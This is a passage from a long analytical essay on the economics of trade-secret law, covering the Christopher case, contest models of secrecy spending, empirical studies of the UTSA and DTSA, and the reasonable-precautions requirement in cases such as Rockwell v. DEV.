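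Friedman and colleagues compare this compromise with the rules of espionage between countries. Governments punish foreign agents who bribe officials or steal documents, but they let one another station military attachés in their capitals, partly because a country can deter its enemies only if they see some of its strength. Firms have a different reason to accept some observation, but they also gain from it when it is mutual.

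The second kind of answer compares the costs and benefits of each method. Friedman and colleagues find reverse engineering harder to judge than accidental loss. A competitor usually knows when it is taking a product apart, so the law could forbid it, and owners waste money on designs that are hard to analyze. But they argue for allowing it anyway, because a court would often struggle to tell reverse engineering from independent discovery, and because a competitor that takes a product apart often learns enough to improve it.

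Congress had recently made a similar distinction for computer chips in the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, which separates piracy from acceptable reverse engineering. Acceptable reverse engineering requires substantial investment and some innovation. Because it takes work, it gives the competitor less of a free ride. Friedman and colleagues add that theft and reverse engineering are substitutes. A law that punishes only theft therefore pushes competitors toward reverse engineering, which is more likely to produce something new.

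This is a reasonable answer to Lemley, but it means that the cost of prevention cannot settle the matter. The laboratory differs from the airplane mainly in its benefit to everyone else, and even that is a matter of degree, because an engineer who worked out DuPont's process from the Christophers' photographs might have found a better way to make methanol.

### What happens when the rival can choose how much to spend

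In the 1991 model, the thief appears only as a probability. Franzoni and Kaushik (2015), in *The optimal scope of trade secrets law*, replaced that probability with a rival firm that decides how much effort to put into discovering the secret. They give the chance of a leak as:

(1 − τ) · x_R / (x_I + x_R)

The firm that owns the secret makes effort x_I, its rival makes effort x_R, and the law has strength τ, from 0 for no protection to 1 for perfect protection. With no protection and equal efforts, the secret has an even chance of leaking. Each unit of effort costs the owner c and the rival s. The owner earns a monopoly profit, π_m, while it keeps the secret. If the secret leaks, the two firms compete and each earns a smaller profit, π_d.

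Each firm chooses its best level of effort given what the other is doing. Without the law, the chance of a leak is then φ = c / (c + s(π_m/π_d − 1)). Under a law of strength τ, the two firms together spend (1 − τ) · π_m · φ(1 − φ) on the contest. A law of strength one half therefore halves both firms' spending and the chance of a leak.

The expression φ(1 − φ) is largest when φ is one half, so the firms spend most when they are evenly matched. When one has a big advantage, neither spends much, because the weaker firm has little chance of winning and the stronger one doesn't need to try hard.

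In this model, stronger trade-secret law encourages invention and reduces spending on the contest, but it also makes a monopoly more likely to last. The law is worthwhile only if the first two effects outweigh the third.

The table below leaves out invention and compares the other two. Its illustrative figures are based on one of Franzoni and Kaushik's market models, in which the firms sell identical products and compete by choosing how much to produce. If a monopoly earns $90 million in that market, two competitors earn $40 million each. A leak therefore reduces the firms' total profit by $10 million and gives consumers an extra $35 million, so society gains $25 million.

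| | A unit of effort costs both firms the same | A unit of effort costs the owner ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak without the law | 44% | 89% |
| Owner's spending without the law | $12.3m | $4.9m |
| Rival's spending without the law | $9.9m | $4.0m |
| Spending that perfect protection saves | $22.2m | $8.9m |
| Expected gain from leaks that perfect protection prevents | $11.1m | $22.2m |

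When effort costs the owner and the rival the same, the law saves twice as much as it costs. When effort costs the owner ten times as much as the rival, the law costs society more than it saves. The owner mostly gives up on guarding the secret, so the law saves little spending, and it prevents many leaks that would have benefited consumers. Franzoni and Kaushik find that, leaving aside the effect on invention, no protection is best in this kind of market if the rival's cost per unit of effort is less than 4/13 of the owner's.

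The best level of protection also depends on how the firms would compete after a leak. Strong protection is best if they would collude, because consumers would gain nothing from the leak. It is also best if they would compete so fiercely that profits almost disappeared, because the rival would have little reason to pursue the secret, but the owner would have a lot to lose and would guard it heavily. The case for protection is weakest between these extremes, especially when the rival would sell a noticeably different product, because consumers gain more from a new kind of sauce than from a second brand of the old one, and the original maker loses fewer customers.

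*Christopher* seems closer to the right-hand column of the table, because a roof over a chemical plant costs far more than an afternoon's flight. The comparison is rough, since the firms in the model can adjust their efforts gradually, while a partial roof would give little protection. But like the $80 million roof, it suggests that an owner facing a very cheap attack and a very expensive defense may not defend itself, which leaves little spending for the law to prevent.

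Including invention changes the result. Franzoni and Kaushik assume that raising the chance of a discovery becomes steadily more expensive. With the standard version of that assumption, they find that maximum protection is best in this kind of market, regardless of the two firms' costs of effort. Weaker protection can be better only if inventors respond relatively little to the prospect of higher profits. The stronger economic argument for the ruling on facts like DuPont's is therefore that firms might develop fewer new processes without such protection.

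Chiang (2025), in *The Economic Structure of Trade Secret Law*, argues that the law's main economic purpose is to discourage owners from protecting their secrets in inefficient ways, rather than to preserve the incentive to invent. One of his reasons is that the requirement of improper conduct, which patent law lacks, would be hard to explain if the law existed mainly to reward inventors. Chiang's theory may well fit trade-secret law as a whole better than the incentive theory does. But it works best where owners would otherwise have bought the precautions, and it is doubtful that DuPont would have built a roof over its plant.

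## Do firms guard less and share more when the law protects their secrets?

The substitution argument depends on whether firms in general, not just DuPont, spend less on hiding their secrets when the law protects them better. Lemley thinks they do, but he considers the money saved on walls and guards a smaller benefit than the increase in sharing. A firm that can sue over a stolen secret can more safely tell others about it, including new staff, suppliers and possible buyers. In his view, trade-secret law therefore spreads information even though it protects only secrets.

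He limits this claim to things that a firm could hide without legal protection. Nobody can sell paper clips and keep their design secret, so protecting the design would not save a firm the effort of hiding it. Coca-Cola can keep its formula secret, because customers can't learn it from the drink and the company can choose how many people to tell.

### Fences and lawsuits

Lemley gives three reasons why private precautions tend to be inefficient. First, courts can often prevent the same loss for less than the cost of a wall. Second, a firm must pay to physically protect every secret it has, but pays for a lawsuit only if someone takes a secret. Third, and most important in his view, hiding information from staff and business partners slows its use and improvement. If each of the sauce company's cooks knows only one step of the fermentation, none is likely to notice that a warmer first week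 would make a later step unnecessary.

Suppose a manufacturer has 40 secrets and must spend $50,000 to lock up each one, or $2 million in all. Lemley cites a 2007 survey in which the median cost of a large trade-secret case was $1.75 million for each side through trial. If each secret has a 1% chance of theft and the manufacturer sues every thief, it can expect 0.4 lawsuits, which would cost the two sides a total of $1.4 million. Lawsuits would then cost $600,000 less than locks, but they would cost more than locks if the chance of theft were above about 1.4%.

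Lemley concedes in a footnote that a fence can cost less than lawsuits when it protects many secrets. If the manufacturer can keep all 40 in one building and guard it for $500,000, the fence is much cheaper. He thinks this is less likely when secrets have to be released to outsiders, "as most of the good ones generally must be". A fence can't protect the sauce company's schedule if the bottling plant across town also knows it.

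### Selling an idea without giving it away

Lemley also thinks trade-secret law helps firms sell information, because it partly solves the information paradox that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Suppose the sauce company offers its fermentation schedule to a large food manufacturer for $1 million. The manufacturer doesn't want to pay before it hears the schedule, which might be worthless or something its own cooks have already tried. But once the sauce company explains the schedule, the manufacturer no longer needs to pay for it. Without legal protection the two firms may never make a deal, even if the manufacturer could use the schedule far more profitably than the sauce company can.

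Under trade-secret law, a manufacturer that hears the schedule in confidence can't use it without permission. The two firms could get much the same result by signing a confidentiality agreement first, but Lemley notes that a buyer may not want to promise not to use an idea before knowing what it is. He says that venture capitalists and Hollywood executives are notorious for refusing to sign. When there is no signed agreement, courts can sometimes infer a duty of confidence from the circumstances. A federal appeals court did this in *Smith v. Dravo Corp.* (1953), where a business owner had revealed confidential information to a company that was considering buying the business.

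It is less clear how much this helps someone pitching to a venture capitalist. A court may hesitate to infer a promise from someone who has just refused to make one, so Lemley's best examples of people who won't sign confidentiality agreements may also be hard for the law to bind. Other firms do sign them. The law professor Hrdy describes the conventional view as being that trade-secret law makes protected sharing easier, but notes that Michael Burstein and others expect some of this sharing to happen through confidentiality agreements anyway.

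### Armed guards, guilds and breakfast cereal

Lemley says there is empirical evidence that firms overinvest in secrecy when they lack legal protection. His main source is Robert Sherwood's book *Intellectual Property and Economic Development* (1990), which looked at business practices in Mexico and Brazil, where trade-secret protection was weak and firms often couldn't rely on the courts. According to Lemley, Sherwood found that companies limited what they disclosed because they doubted that a court would stop others from using it. They might keep production in-house even if an outside manufacturer could use the process more efficiently. They might also build walls, hire armed guards, and employ relatives instead of strangers who would do the job better.

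Sherwood's findings closely match what Friedman and colleagues predicted in 1991, including the hiring of relatives. But Mexico and Brazil differed from the United States in more than their trade-secret law. A factory owner may hire armed guards because of ordinary robbers. Courts that work badly also enforce contracts badly, so an owner may hire a cousin because a contract with a stranger would be hard to enforce. Sherwood's firms show how companies behave when much of the legal system is unreliable, and abolishing trade-secret law in a country with good courts would be a much smaller change.

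Japan makes the comparison between countries harder still. Lemley cites Hideo Nakoshi, who in 1993 tried to explain why Japan had managed so long without a trade-secret statute like the one it had just adopted. Nakoshi said that Japanese businesspeople assumed trust and found it awkward to insist on formal confidentiality agreements, and that many employees stayed with one company for life, so they never took its secrets to a competitor. Japan fits Lemley's theory well if lifetime employment was partly an expensive way to keep secrets. But if companies had other reasons for it, Japan had weak legal protection and apparently little need for extra precautions.

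Lemley's historical example is the medieval guilds. He writes that they put draconian limits on workers' movements and on competing firms because they lacked legal means to protect their technical knowledge. But according to another footnote in the same article, most European states had laws by the Renaissance that protected businesses, notably the guilds, against people who used their secret processes without permission. The difference in period might reconcile the two statements, but the footnote also says that governments and guilds restricted workers' mobility in the centuries before the Industrial Revolution, when many of those laws were in force. The guilds seem to have wanted both legal protection and control over their workers.

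The modern example is from Michael Pollan's *The Omnivore's Dilemma* (2006). Cereal makers go to great trouble to hide new products for a few months' lead, and they design the cereals in their own machine shop instead of hiring specialists. In the United States, an unreleased recipe can be a trade secret, though rivals may reverse engineer the cereal once it is on sale. A cereal executive nevertheless told Pollan that recipes are not intellectual property. So cereal makers spend heavily on secrecy even though they already have trade-secret protection. They might spend even more without it, but we can't tell from Pollan's account.

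Risch offers a better anecdote, because it compares two offices of the same company. A client told him it had set up a new development center in China with fingerprint scanners, almost no internet access, filters on outgoing email, special locks on the computers and disabled CD-ROM drives. The company had not taken these precautions in the United States. Risch says the client treated the two offices differently only because it doubted it could enforce trade-secret rights in China.

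*The Trade Secret-Contract Interface* (2018), a post on the legal blog Written Description, calls this "hardly empirically bulletproof" but takes it to suggest that contracts alone protect information so poorly that companies change what they spend. Even that inference may be too strong, because the client may have doubted that Chinese courts would enforce its contracts either, and may have expected more attempts at theft in China. Risch gives no figures, so it is unclear whether the scanners and filters cost a lot or very little compared with the value of the secrets.

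Risch thinks firms would use fences, passwords, confidentiality agreements and cameras to some extent under any law, but that trade-secret law makes more difference to the costly rearrangements Friedman and colleagues described, such as hiring relatives or splitting up a secret. Security budgets don't record those rearrangements.

These anecdotes make it plausible that some firms take expensive precautions when they can't rely on the law, but they don't show how much of that expense trade-secret law removes. To measure that, one would want to compare similar firms when the law changed for only some of them and everything else stayed the same.

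### What happened when states adopted the UTSA

American states provided something close to an experiment, because they adopted the UTSA in different years and it changed the law more in some states than in others. The economist Ivan Png built an index of each state's protection for trade secrets, from 0 to 1, by averaging scores for six features of the law, such as whether an owner must be using the secret continuously and how large punitive damages can be. On this index, the UTSA raised protection in Illinois from 0 to 0.70 in 1988, but in California only from 0.22 to 0.47 in 1985. Protection fell slightly in Arkansas and Pennsylvania, where the courts' earlier rules had favored owners more.

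In *Law and Innovation*, Png (2017) used this variation to study spending on research and development between 1979 and 1998. The UTSA was associated with 3.2% more R&D at the average pharmaceutical company and 3.1% more at the average maker of computers and office equipment. He found no significant change among makers of soaps and cleaners or of industrial machinery.

In a companion paper, *Secrecy and Patents* (2017), Png studied patents, measuring each manufacturer's exposure to the UTSA by the states in which it did its research. A company with laboratories in Illinois, for example, gained more protection than one with laboratories in California. States might have adopted the UTSA for reasons connected with innovation, which would distort the comparison, so Png used three other uniform laws from the same period to help predict when a state would adopt it. The UTSA was associated with 38.6%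 fewer patents after one year and with smaller reductions later.

Neither result measures precautions. A company that does more research may have more to hide and therefore take more precautions. A company that patents less is presumably keeping more of its inventions secret, so its total security spending could rise even if it spent less on each secret. Png's model of the choice between patents and secrecy can't show a saving because it treats the cost of keeping a technology secret, including security measures, as constant.

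One of his findings does come close to the substitution argument. When trade-secret law became stronger, patenting fell more at companies in places where courts were less willing to enforce noncompete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor. These companies were less able to use contracts to keep departing staff from joining rivals. This fits Lemley's view that the law takes the place of contractual restrictions, although the change was in the number of patents, not in the number or severity of the restrictions.

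The fall in patents looks worse for the idea that firms share more, because it means fewer published descriptions of inventions. Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, also used the UTSA and found that stronger protection disproportionately reduced patenting of processes. DuPont's method of making methanol was a process. Their simulations suggest that the lost disclosure can have large effects on later innovation.

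Lemley would probably reply that the public loses less than this implies. He notes that many companies discourage their engineers from reading patents, and that patents often tell scientists little of use. An explanation given in confidence to a manufacturing partner may do more good than a published document that few engineers read. But Bone objects, in a passage that Written Description quotes, that the partner may profit from the general knowledge in later work but cannot teach it to anyone else.

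### Fracking fluid and annual reports

The most direct test of private sharing comes from oil and gas wells. *Keeping Invention Confidential* (Cunningham and Kapacinskaite, 2026) studies hydraulic fracturing, in which companies pump fluid underground to crack rock. In the states studied, a company must disclose the ingredients of its fluid to regulators unless it can substantiate a claim that an ingredient is a trade secret. These claims record which wells used secret ingredients. The study covers more than 47,000 wells between 2014 and 2018 and compares states where the DTSA of 2016 greatly strengthened protection with states where protection was already strong.

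*Want More Innovation?*, a summary for managers from INSEAD Knowledge, reports that the share of wells with at least one secret ingredient rose by 22 percentage points in Arkansas, Louisiana and Pennsylvania, where the DTSA changed the law most. The share of ingredients kept secret in each well rose by 3.7 points, from a starting level of 2.2%. Companies also obtained more of their secret ingredients from other firms, which suggests that suppliers had become more willing to share them with customers. This is better support for Lemley's prediction than any of his own examples.

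The evidence is still indirect, because a supplier can sell a secret fluid without explaining how it is made. According to the summary, firms only "ostensibly" shared more. Some of the increase may also come from companies claiming secrecy for ingredients they would previously have disclosed, although the summary reports that they also introduced new secret ingredients at higher rates. Wells with secret ingredients produced 26% more oil on average, but Kapacinskaite and Cunningham found that the DTSA had only a limited additional effect on the productivity associated with trade secrets.

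Hussinger (2026), in *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?*, used a broader sample of 7,590 publicly listed American companies and checked whether their annual reports declared trade secrets between 2011 and 2023. The DTSA took effect everywhere at once, so Hussinger compared industries. After the law changed, declarations rose more in industries where they had already been common, and service companies accounted for this difference. First-time declarations rose most in manufacturing, particularly in industries that do a lot of research.

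Png found that firms patented less after the UTSA, but neither the fracking study nor Hussinger's found such a decline after the DTSA. The DTSA added a federal claim to existing state laws, so it may have given firms less reason than the UTSA did to switch from patents to secrecy.

The fracking study comes closest to measuring whether firms share more, but neither study measures whether they guard less. A company can tell its investors that it has trade secrets without changing how it guards them. No study since 2020 appears to have measured what firms spend on guarding secrets before and after a change in trade-secret law. So 35 years after Friedman and colleagues predicted that weaker law would make information more expensive to protect, their prediction remains largely untested.

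The cost of guarding secrets would be difficult to measure. A company's firewall protects its payroll and customer records as well as its secrets, and its accounts don't record what it loses by hiring a less capable relative to keep a secret safe. The UTSA would also be an awkward test of whether legal protection reduces precautions, because it made reasonable precautions a condition of protection, which could itself raise spending.

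European firms' accounts of their own habits give the substitution argument only limited support. In a European Commission study of trade secrets in the data economy, companies mainly treated trade-secret status as a supplementary layer of protection, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *European Commission publishes report on the legal protection of trade secrets*. This suggests that firms more often add legal protection to their other measures than substitute it for them, though they might take even more measures without it. Better European evidence may follow, since Dubey (2026) wrote in August 2026 that the Commission was about to conduct its first comprehensive evaluation of the EU's trade-secrets directive.

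### Would contracts do the same work?

Even good data on security spending would not show how much of any saving comes from trade-secret law rather than ordinary contract and tort law. In 1998 Bone recommended protecting secrets mostly by contract. In *The (Still) Shaky Foundations of Trade Secret Law* (2014), he considered the replies of Lemley, Risch and others, and remained skeptical.

Bone responds that recent defenders of the substitution argument have added little to it, and that some of them ignore the costs of detecting thefts and going to court. Lawsuits looked cheaper than locks for the manufacturer with 40 secrets partly because of the assumption that it would learn of every theft. If it needs cameras and computer logs to detect thefts, it has to pay for them before anyone steals anything, and probably for all 40 secrets.

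He also doubts that the law does much to encourage invention. Firms already have commercial reasons to develop things like customer lists and business plans, and patents may indirectly encourage research that produces unpatentable results. Trade-secret law may even draw investment away from patentable inventions by making unpatentable information more valuable to its owner. Png found higher R&D in some industries, which suggests that firms did respond to the law but doesn't show whether they moved toward more useful research.

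Bone also argued that the growing number of thefts and lawsuits showed that the law wasn't deterring thieves well enough. Risch replies that owners may have become better at detecting theft, and that if the law leads owners to spend less on protection, we should expect thieves to succeed more often. This is a fair answer, but it is one more reason crime figures are a poor test of the substitution argument.

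Lemley's main reply to Bone is that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas trade-secret law also reaches strangers and companies that knowingly receive a stolen secret. Written Description gives the example of Waymo, which sued Uber after a Waymo engineer went to work there, allegedly with 14,000 confidential files. Waymo had no contract with Uber but could sue under trade-secret law. A win might have stopped Uber's self-driving car work for years, but the case settled.

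Risch adds that contracts would be a nuisance even where people were willing to sign them. A company that relied on contracts alone might need a separate agreement with every visiting vendor, each of the vendor's employees, and every public official who might see the secret. Under trade-secret law, a court can treat some of these people as low-risk and find the company's precautions reasonable without a signature from each.

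In practice, it probably matters more that the law covers companies like Uber, which made no promise to the secret's owner but hired someone who had, than that it covers strangers. Most strangers who steal secrets break some other law anyway, and cases like the Christophers' are unusual.

Png found that many firms patented less after their state adopted the UTSA, even though they could already use contracts and sue trespassers before it did. They evidently thought the statute gave them something that contracts and trespass suits did not. Bone could accept this and still argue that the law harms society on balance, because a firm's preference for secrecy doesn't show that the public benefits from it.

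Protecting secrets by contract has its own disadvantages. The law professor Deepa Varadarajan, whose work Written Description discusses, argues that firms already use contracts to get around the limits of trade-secret law by claiming information that isn't secret, forbidding customers to reverse engineer products, and barring employees from working for competitors. Written Description questions whether the problem is as serious as she suggests. But if Congress and the states abolished trade-secret law, firms would have more reason to write such terms, and Bone's alternative might restrict information more than the law he wants to replace.

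### Sharing without permission

Lemley has in mind deliberate sharing, in which the owner decides whom to tell and the law stops those people from telling others. Pedraza-Fariña (2017), in *Spill Your (Trade) Secrets*, draws on studies in economic sociology to describe a less orderly kind. She argues that in complex fields where knowledge advances quickly and is spread across many firms, new ideas come from informal networks of people who learn from and work with each other across company lines.

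An engineer with a stubborn problem might mention it to a friend at a competing firm, without a manager's approval, and get a useful hint in return. That hint may be a trade secret. Stronger trade-secret law could make a company more willing to share information with its suppliers while making its engineers more afraid to talk to their friends. Lemley's theory explains sharing with suppliers well, but conversations between friends may matter more in the industries that Pedraza-Fariña describes.

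Economists have reasons to expect an effect in either direction. Wang (2023) cites a model by Fosfuri and Rønde in which stronger trade-secret protection lowers workers' wages, which makes it cheaper for firms to locate near each other, and more knowledge then passes between them. Wang used the states' adoption of the UTSA to test whether such laws reduce technology spillovers, the benefits firms get from one another's research. Hussinger cites this work as evidence that the laws reduce spillovers, and attributes the reduction mainly to employees moving between firms less often.

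In *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay studied a more aggressive form of protection, under which courts in some states let an employer restrict an inventor's move to another firm if the inventor would "inevitably disclose" its secrets there. They compared the patent records of affected inventors with those of other American inventors and found that strengthening protection in this way harmed innovation. However, the doctrine goes well beyond the rule in *Christopher* because it can restrain a person who has not taken anything.

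## If the law replaces precautions, why must owners still take them?

If the sauce company stops guarding its fermentation schedule because it trusts the courts, it may lose its trade secret. Under the substitution argument, the law should spare owners the cost of secrecy, but the UTSA and the DTSA protect only owners who have taken reasonable measures. Lemley reports that several scholars consider this spending wasteful because its purpose is to keep information from spreading. One of them, Kitch, read *Christopher* as a ruling against wasteful expenditure. According to Lemley, he thought it made no sense to require proof of an owner's efforts, except perhaps as evidence that a secret existed.

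Judges used to care less about the owner's efforts, which were only one of six factors in the 1939 *Restatement*. They had little sympathy for a defendant who had behaved badly and argued that the owner should have been more careful. IPWatchdog (2022) describes a judge who compared this argument to a car thief's complaint that the driver had left the keys in the car. Courts became stricter with owners from the 1980s, as more states adopted the UTSA and judges began to treat secrets more like property, whose owners should mark the boundaries.

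### The drawings outside the vault

Posner (1991) tried to explain the requirement in *Rockwell Graphic Systems, Incorporated v. DEV Industries, Incorporated*, the same year he published his economic analysis with Friedman and Landes. Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and replacement parts for them. It often hired independent machine shops to make the parts, and gave each shop a "piece part drawing" with the materials, dimensions, tolerances and manufacturing methods. Rockwell believed that nobody could work all this out from the part itself. It had not patented the parts, and relied on keeping the drawings secret.

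Two employees with access to the drawings went to work for DEV, a competitor. Fleck left Rockwell in 1975 and became DEV's president three years later. Peloso joined DEV the following year, after Rockwell fired him when a security guard caught him taking drawings out of its plant. Rockwell sued in 1984 and, through the court's disclosure process, found 600 piece part drawings at DEV, 100 of them Rockwell's. DEV said it had obtained them lawfully from Rockwell's customers or machine shops, but it couldn't show which customers or shops had supplied them.

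Rockwell kept the originals in a vault, in a building that only authorized employees could enter. Most of these were engineers, of whom Rockwell had 200. They signed confidentiality agreements and had to sign each drawing out, but they could make copies, which they were supposed to destroy after use. The machine shops signed agreements too, and every drawing they received carried a stamp saying it was proprietary. But Rockwell didn't make the shops return the drawings, because it might order the same part again. Shops that bid for a job and lost could also keep their copies, since they might win the next one. Tens of thousands of copies were therefore outside the vault, many outside the company.

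The trial judge, following a magistrate's advice, decided that Rockwell had made only perfunctory efforts at secrecy and so had no trade secrets. The judge relied partly on the fact that Rockwell's customers also had thousands of drawings, but those were assembly drawings, which came with every press and which Rockwell did not claim as secrets. Posner and his two colleagues reversed the decision, holding only that a reasonable jury could find that Rockwell had done enough.

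### What a court can learn from a precaution

Rockwell had no direct proof that Fleck and Peloso stole the 100 drawings. Posner reasoned that the better Rockwell had guarded them, the less likely DEV was to have obtained them honestly, and so the more easily a jury could infer theft.

Posner's reason supports requiring paperwork, such as confidentiality stamps and agreements, more than it supports requiring guards. Suppose a careless company has a 10% chance of losing a drawing to a rival through theft, and another 10% chance of losing it lawfully, perhaps through a machine shop that never promised to keep it secret. If the rival turns out to have the drawing, theft and an honest explanation are equally likely. Paperwork might reduce the chance of lawful loss to 1% and of theft to 8%, so that a drawing found at the rival would have an 89% chance of having been stolen. A night guard might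 halve the chance of theft but leave the chance of lawful loss unchanged, and the chance that the rival stole the drawing would then fall to 33%. The guard may be well worth his wages, but hiring him makes the company's case harder to prove.

Posner also thought that precautions show that a secret is valuable. He reasoned that if Rockwell had spent only "paltry resources" on protecting the drawings, they couldn't have been worth much, and courts are too expensive to use on worthless secrets. But if the substitution argument is right, owners of valuable secrets may also spend very little. In the earlier example, a rival had an even chance of reverse engineering a $100 million secret, and the owner spent nothing on preventing theft once the law protected it. A judge who sees low spending therefore can't easily tell whether the secret is worth little or the owner is relying on the courts to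 protect it.

High spending on precautions doesn't prove that a secret is valuable either, because a company can protect a customer list that no competitor would want. The online review journal Jotwell describes Hrdy's argument that a trade secret must have commercial value that comes from its secrecy, and presents it as a challenge to Landes and Posner's economics. If Hrdy is right, an owner needs better evidence of value than its precautions.

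Posner's other reason applies when a secret is already available to others. If Rockwell had given the piece part drawings to its customers without conditions, DEV could have asked a customer for copies. Rockwell would then get a windfall if it could collect damages merely because DEV had taken the drawings from Rockwell instead. Posner compared this to punishing someone for stealing property that the owner had abandoned.

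That is a good reason to ask whether the information was still secret, but secrecy is already a separate requirement under the UTSA. The precautions requirement matters mainly when few people know the secret but any of them is free to pass it on. It may also help honest competitors avoid using a secret by mistake. Posner compared it to the rule that trademark owners must act against infringers, which exists partly because someone might otherwise use a mark without knowing that it belonged to anyone. An engineer who finds a drawing that isn't stamped confidential could make the same mistake.

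### "Perfect security is not optimum security"

Rockwell could have limited copying, required the machine shops to return their drawings, and kept piece part drawings under tighter control than assembly drawings. Posner asked whether the benefits of this extra security would have exceeded its costs, including the disruption to work, and concluded that "perfect security is not optimum security". If Rockwell had banned copying, a team of engineers would have had to pass a single drawing around or huddle over it in one room. The machine shops could hardly have made the parts, so Rockwell might have had to make them itself.

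Some invented figures illustrate how large these indirect costs can be. Suppose each of the 200 engineers costs Rockwell $100,000 a year, and a ban on copying wastes 5% of their time. The ban then costs $1 million a year, not counting any spending on locks. If the drawings are worth $20 million and the ban reduces the yearly chance of losing them from 4% to 2%, it prevents an expected loss of only $400,000 a year, so Rockwell should let its engineers make copies.

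Posner warned that companies would have less reason to look for better production methods if the law protected only owners who took "extravagant, productivity-impairing measures". His version of the requirement therefore limits how much owners must spend. He admitted that courts can't answer the question of whether precautions are reasonable as precisely as he had framed it. The answer requires estimates from people who know the industry, so he thought judges should decide without a trial only in extreme cases.

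Posner considered what secrecy costs the owner, but Lemley thinks its cost to everyone else matters too. He accepts the view of Friedman and colleagues that the law should protect a secret only when enforcement costs less than secrecy would, provided that society's losses from secrecy are included. Including them makes a ban on copying drawings look even worse, because a machine shop that never sees a drawing can't suggest a better way to make the part.

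### Inventions that nobody can hide

Lemley begins his own answer to the puzzle by arguing that if courts protected information that wasn't secret, people would hesitate to use any idea they hadn't developed themselves, for fear of a lawsuit. He gives the example of *United States Sporting Products v. Johnny Stewart Game Calls*, in which a court protected recordings of bird calls that were already on sale, because collecting them had taken a lot of work.

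In Lemley's view, the secrecy requirement steers each invention toward the right kind of protection. The inventor of something that can't be hidden, like the paper clip, should get a patent or nothing, and trade-secret law is for secrets like Coca-Cola's formula. Software source code is a harder case because a competitor can reconstruct it from the product, but only with difficulty. Trade-secret protection might tempt owners of such inventions to keep secret what they would otherwise have patented and published. Lemley thinks this temptation is small because others are allowed to reverse engineer the invention. He cites Petra Moser's study of more than 7,000 inventions from 1851 to 1915, which found that inventors were more likely to choose patents over secrecy as reverse engineering became more feasible.

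This account convincingly explains why the information must be secret, but it explains much less about why the owner must have worked to keep it secret. Whether a company can hide an invention depends mostly on the invention. If the sauce company leaves its schedule in an unlocked drawer and nobody reads it, the schedule is still the sort of secret that Lemley wants the law to cover, and a court could see this without asking how the company stored it.

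The puzzle would matter less if owners relied mostly on contracts, as Bone recommends. A cook who breaks a signed promise of confidentiality may owe damages even if the company's precautions were too weak for a trade-secret claim.

### Precautions against honest people

Three California lawyers, Slaby, Chapman and O'Hara (1989), give a more practical answer in *Trade Secret Protection*. They read the cases as requiring efforts rigorous enough that a rival would have to use improper means to get the secret, but not efforts that would defeat those means as well. On this reading, owners must take precautions against honest visitors, customers and suppliers, such as a fence around DuPont's plant, while the law replaces more expensive precautions against spies, such as a roof over it.

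This removes most of the contradiction, and it fits some cases that owners have lost. Slaby and colleagues describe *Electro-Craft v. Controlled Motion* (1983), in which a maker of electric motors failed to win protection in Minnesota. An honest rival could have learned a good deal by walking into its main plant, which had seven unlocked entrances and no signs restricting access. The company also gave informal tours without telling visitors that anything was confidential, and once held an open house where the public could watch the manufacturing.

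Some owners might prefer to take no special precautions, because visible precautions reveal that there is something to protect. Taking none may even be the cheapest way to keep a secret, but Slaby and colleagues warn that this plan "is sure to fail" in court.

### How often owners lose

Two counts based on data from the legal-data company Lex Machina differ widely on how often courts find that a trade-secret owner failed to maintain secrecy. Bailey (2018), in *Trade Secret Litigation Report 2018*, listed 88 federal cases that ended with this finding between 2009 and mid-2018, roughly 1% of the about 8,850 trade-secret cases that owners filed over the same period. Law360's *‘Reasonable Measures’ For Protecting Trade Secrets* (2019) put the share at 11% of contested cases. The difference probably arises because most owners and defendants settle, or agree on a judgment, before a court rules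 on anything.

In Bailey's 88 cases, courts made the finding on summary judgment in 65 and at trial in only 11. Posner had said that judges should rarely decide the question without a trial, but they often seem to, though many of these may have been the extreme cases he had in mind as exceptions. More owners lost, in 109 cases, because they couldn't say clearly what their secret was.

Later figures are less specific. Yoches and Rice (2020), in *How to earn protection for trade secrets*, reported that courts had dismissed about 14% of cases since the DTSA on the pleadings or on summary judgment, many for lack of reasonable efforts. Chicago Lawyer (2026) gives Lex Machina's newest numbers, which don't show how many owners lost because of their precautions. Federal filings rose from nearly 1,100 in 2022 to 1,550 in 2025. About 65% of cases settled, defendants won 4%, and owners won 15%, or 4%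 excluding judgments that defendants had agreed to or failed to contest. The other 16% ended on procedural grounds, which can include contested dismissals.

As the Law360 article points out, all of these counts leave out owners who never sued because their lawyers told them they had done too little to protect their secrets. They also leave out owners who settled for small sums for the same reason.

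### Where courts set the bar

*Even If “Secret,” Information Will Not Qualify As a “Trade Secret”* (Steinmeyer, 2019) describes *Abrasic 90 v. Weldcote Metals*, a case that shows how little some owners do to protect their information. The longtime president of CGW, a maker of grinding discs, left to start a competitor, Weldcote. He took a flash drive with information about CGW's prices, customers and suppliers. A second CGW employee joined him and brought more information. Weldcote used some of it as a benchmark and gave some to its sales representatives, with instructions to go after CGW's key distributors.

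CGW asked for a preliminary injunction to restrain Weldcote while the case continued. Judge Tharp refused, largely because CGW had taken "almost no measures" to protect the information. He found so many gaps in its security that he had trouble saying which was the worst. CGW had no confidentiality agreements with its employees and no real confidentiality policy. It hadn't trained its staff, limited access to those who needed the information, or asked departing employees to return or delete what they had.

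Rockwell had also lost information to insiders, but it used signed agreements and a sign-out system, and its guard caught one of the insiders in the act. CGW could have had agreements, labels and exit interviews for very little money. But its former president almost certainly knew without a label that the price list was sensitive, so the ruling did little for honest people in that case. If the ruling did any good, it did so by persuading other companies to write a policy.

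Courts disagree about how much more than this an owner needs. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review* contrasts two federal appeals from 2025. In *Samuel Sherbrooke Corporate v. Mayer*, confidentiality agreements with employees were enough for an insurance company's claim to survive an early request for dismissal. In *Snyder v. Beam Technologies*, a man lost a claim over a list of more than 40,000 insurance brokers after he had emailed it to several colleagues with no password or confidentiality notice, then told the chief executive that he had shared it on purpose. Snyder had done almost nothing to protect the list, so the two decisions are easy to reconcile. *Sherbrooke* is harder to reconcile with *Negative v. McNamara*, from March 2025. According to Mondaq's *Court Rejects DTSA Claim Over Inadequate Efforts to Protect Alleged Trade Secrets*, a New York judge dismissed an employer's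 claim at the same early stage, even though the employer said it required multi-factor authentication and limited access to files.

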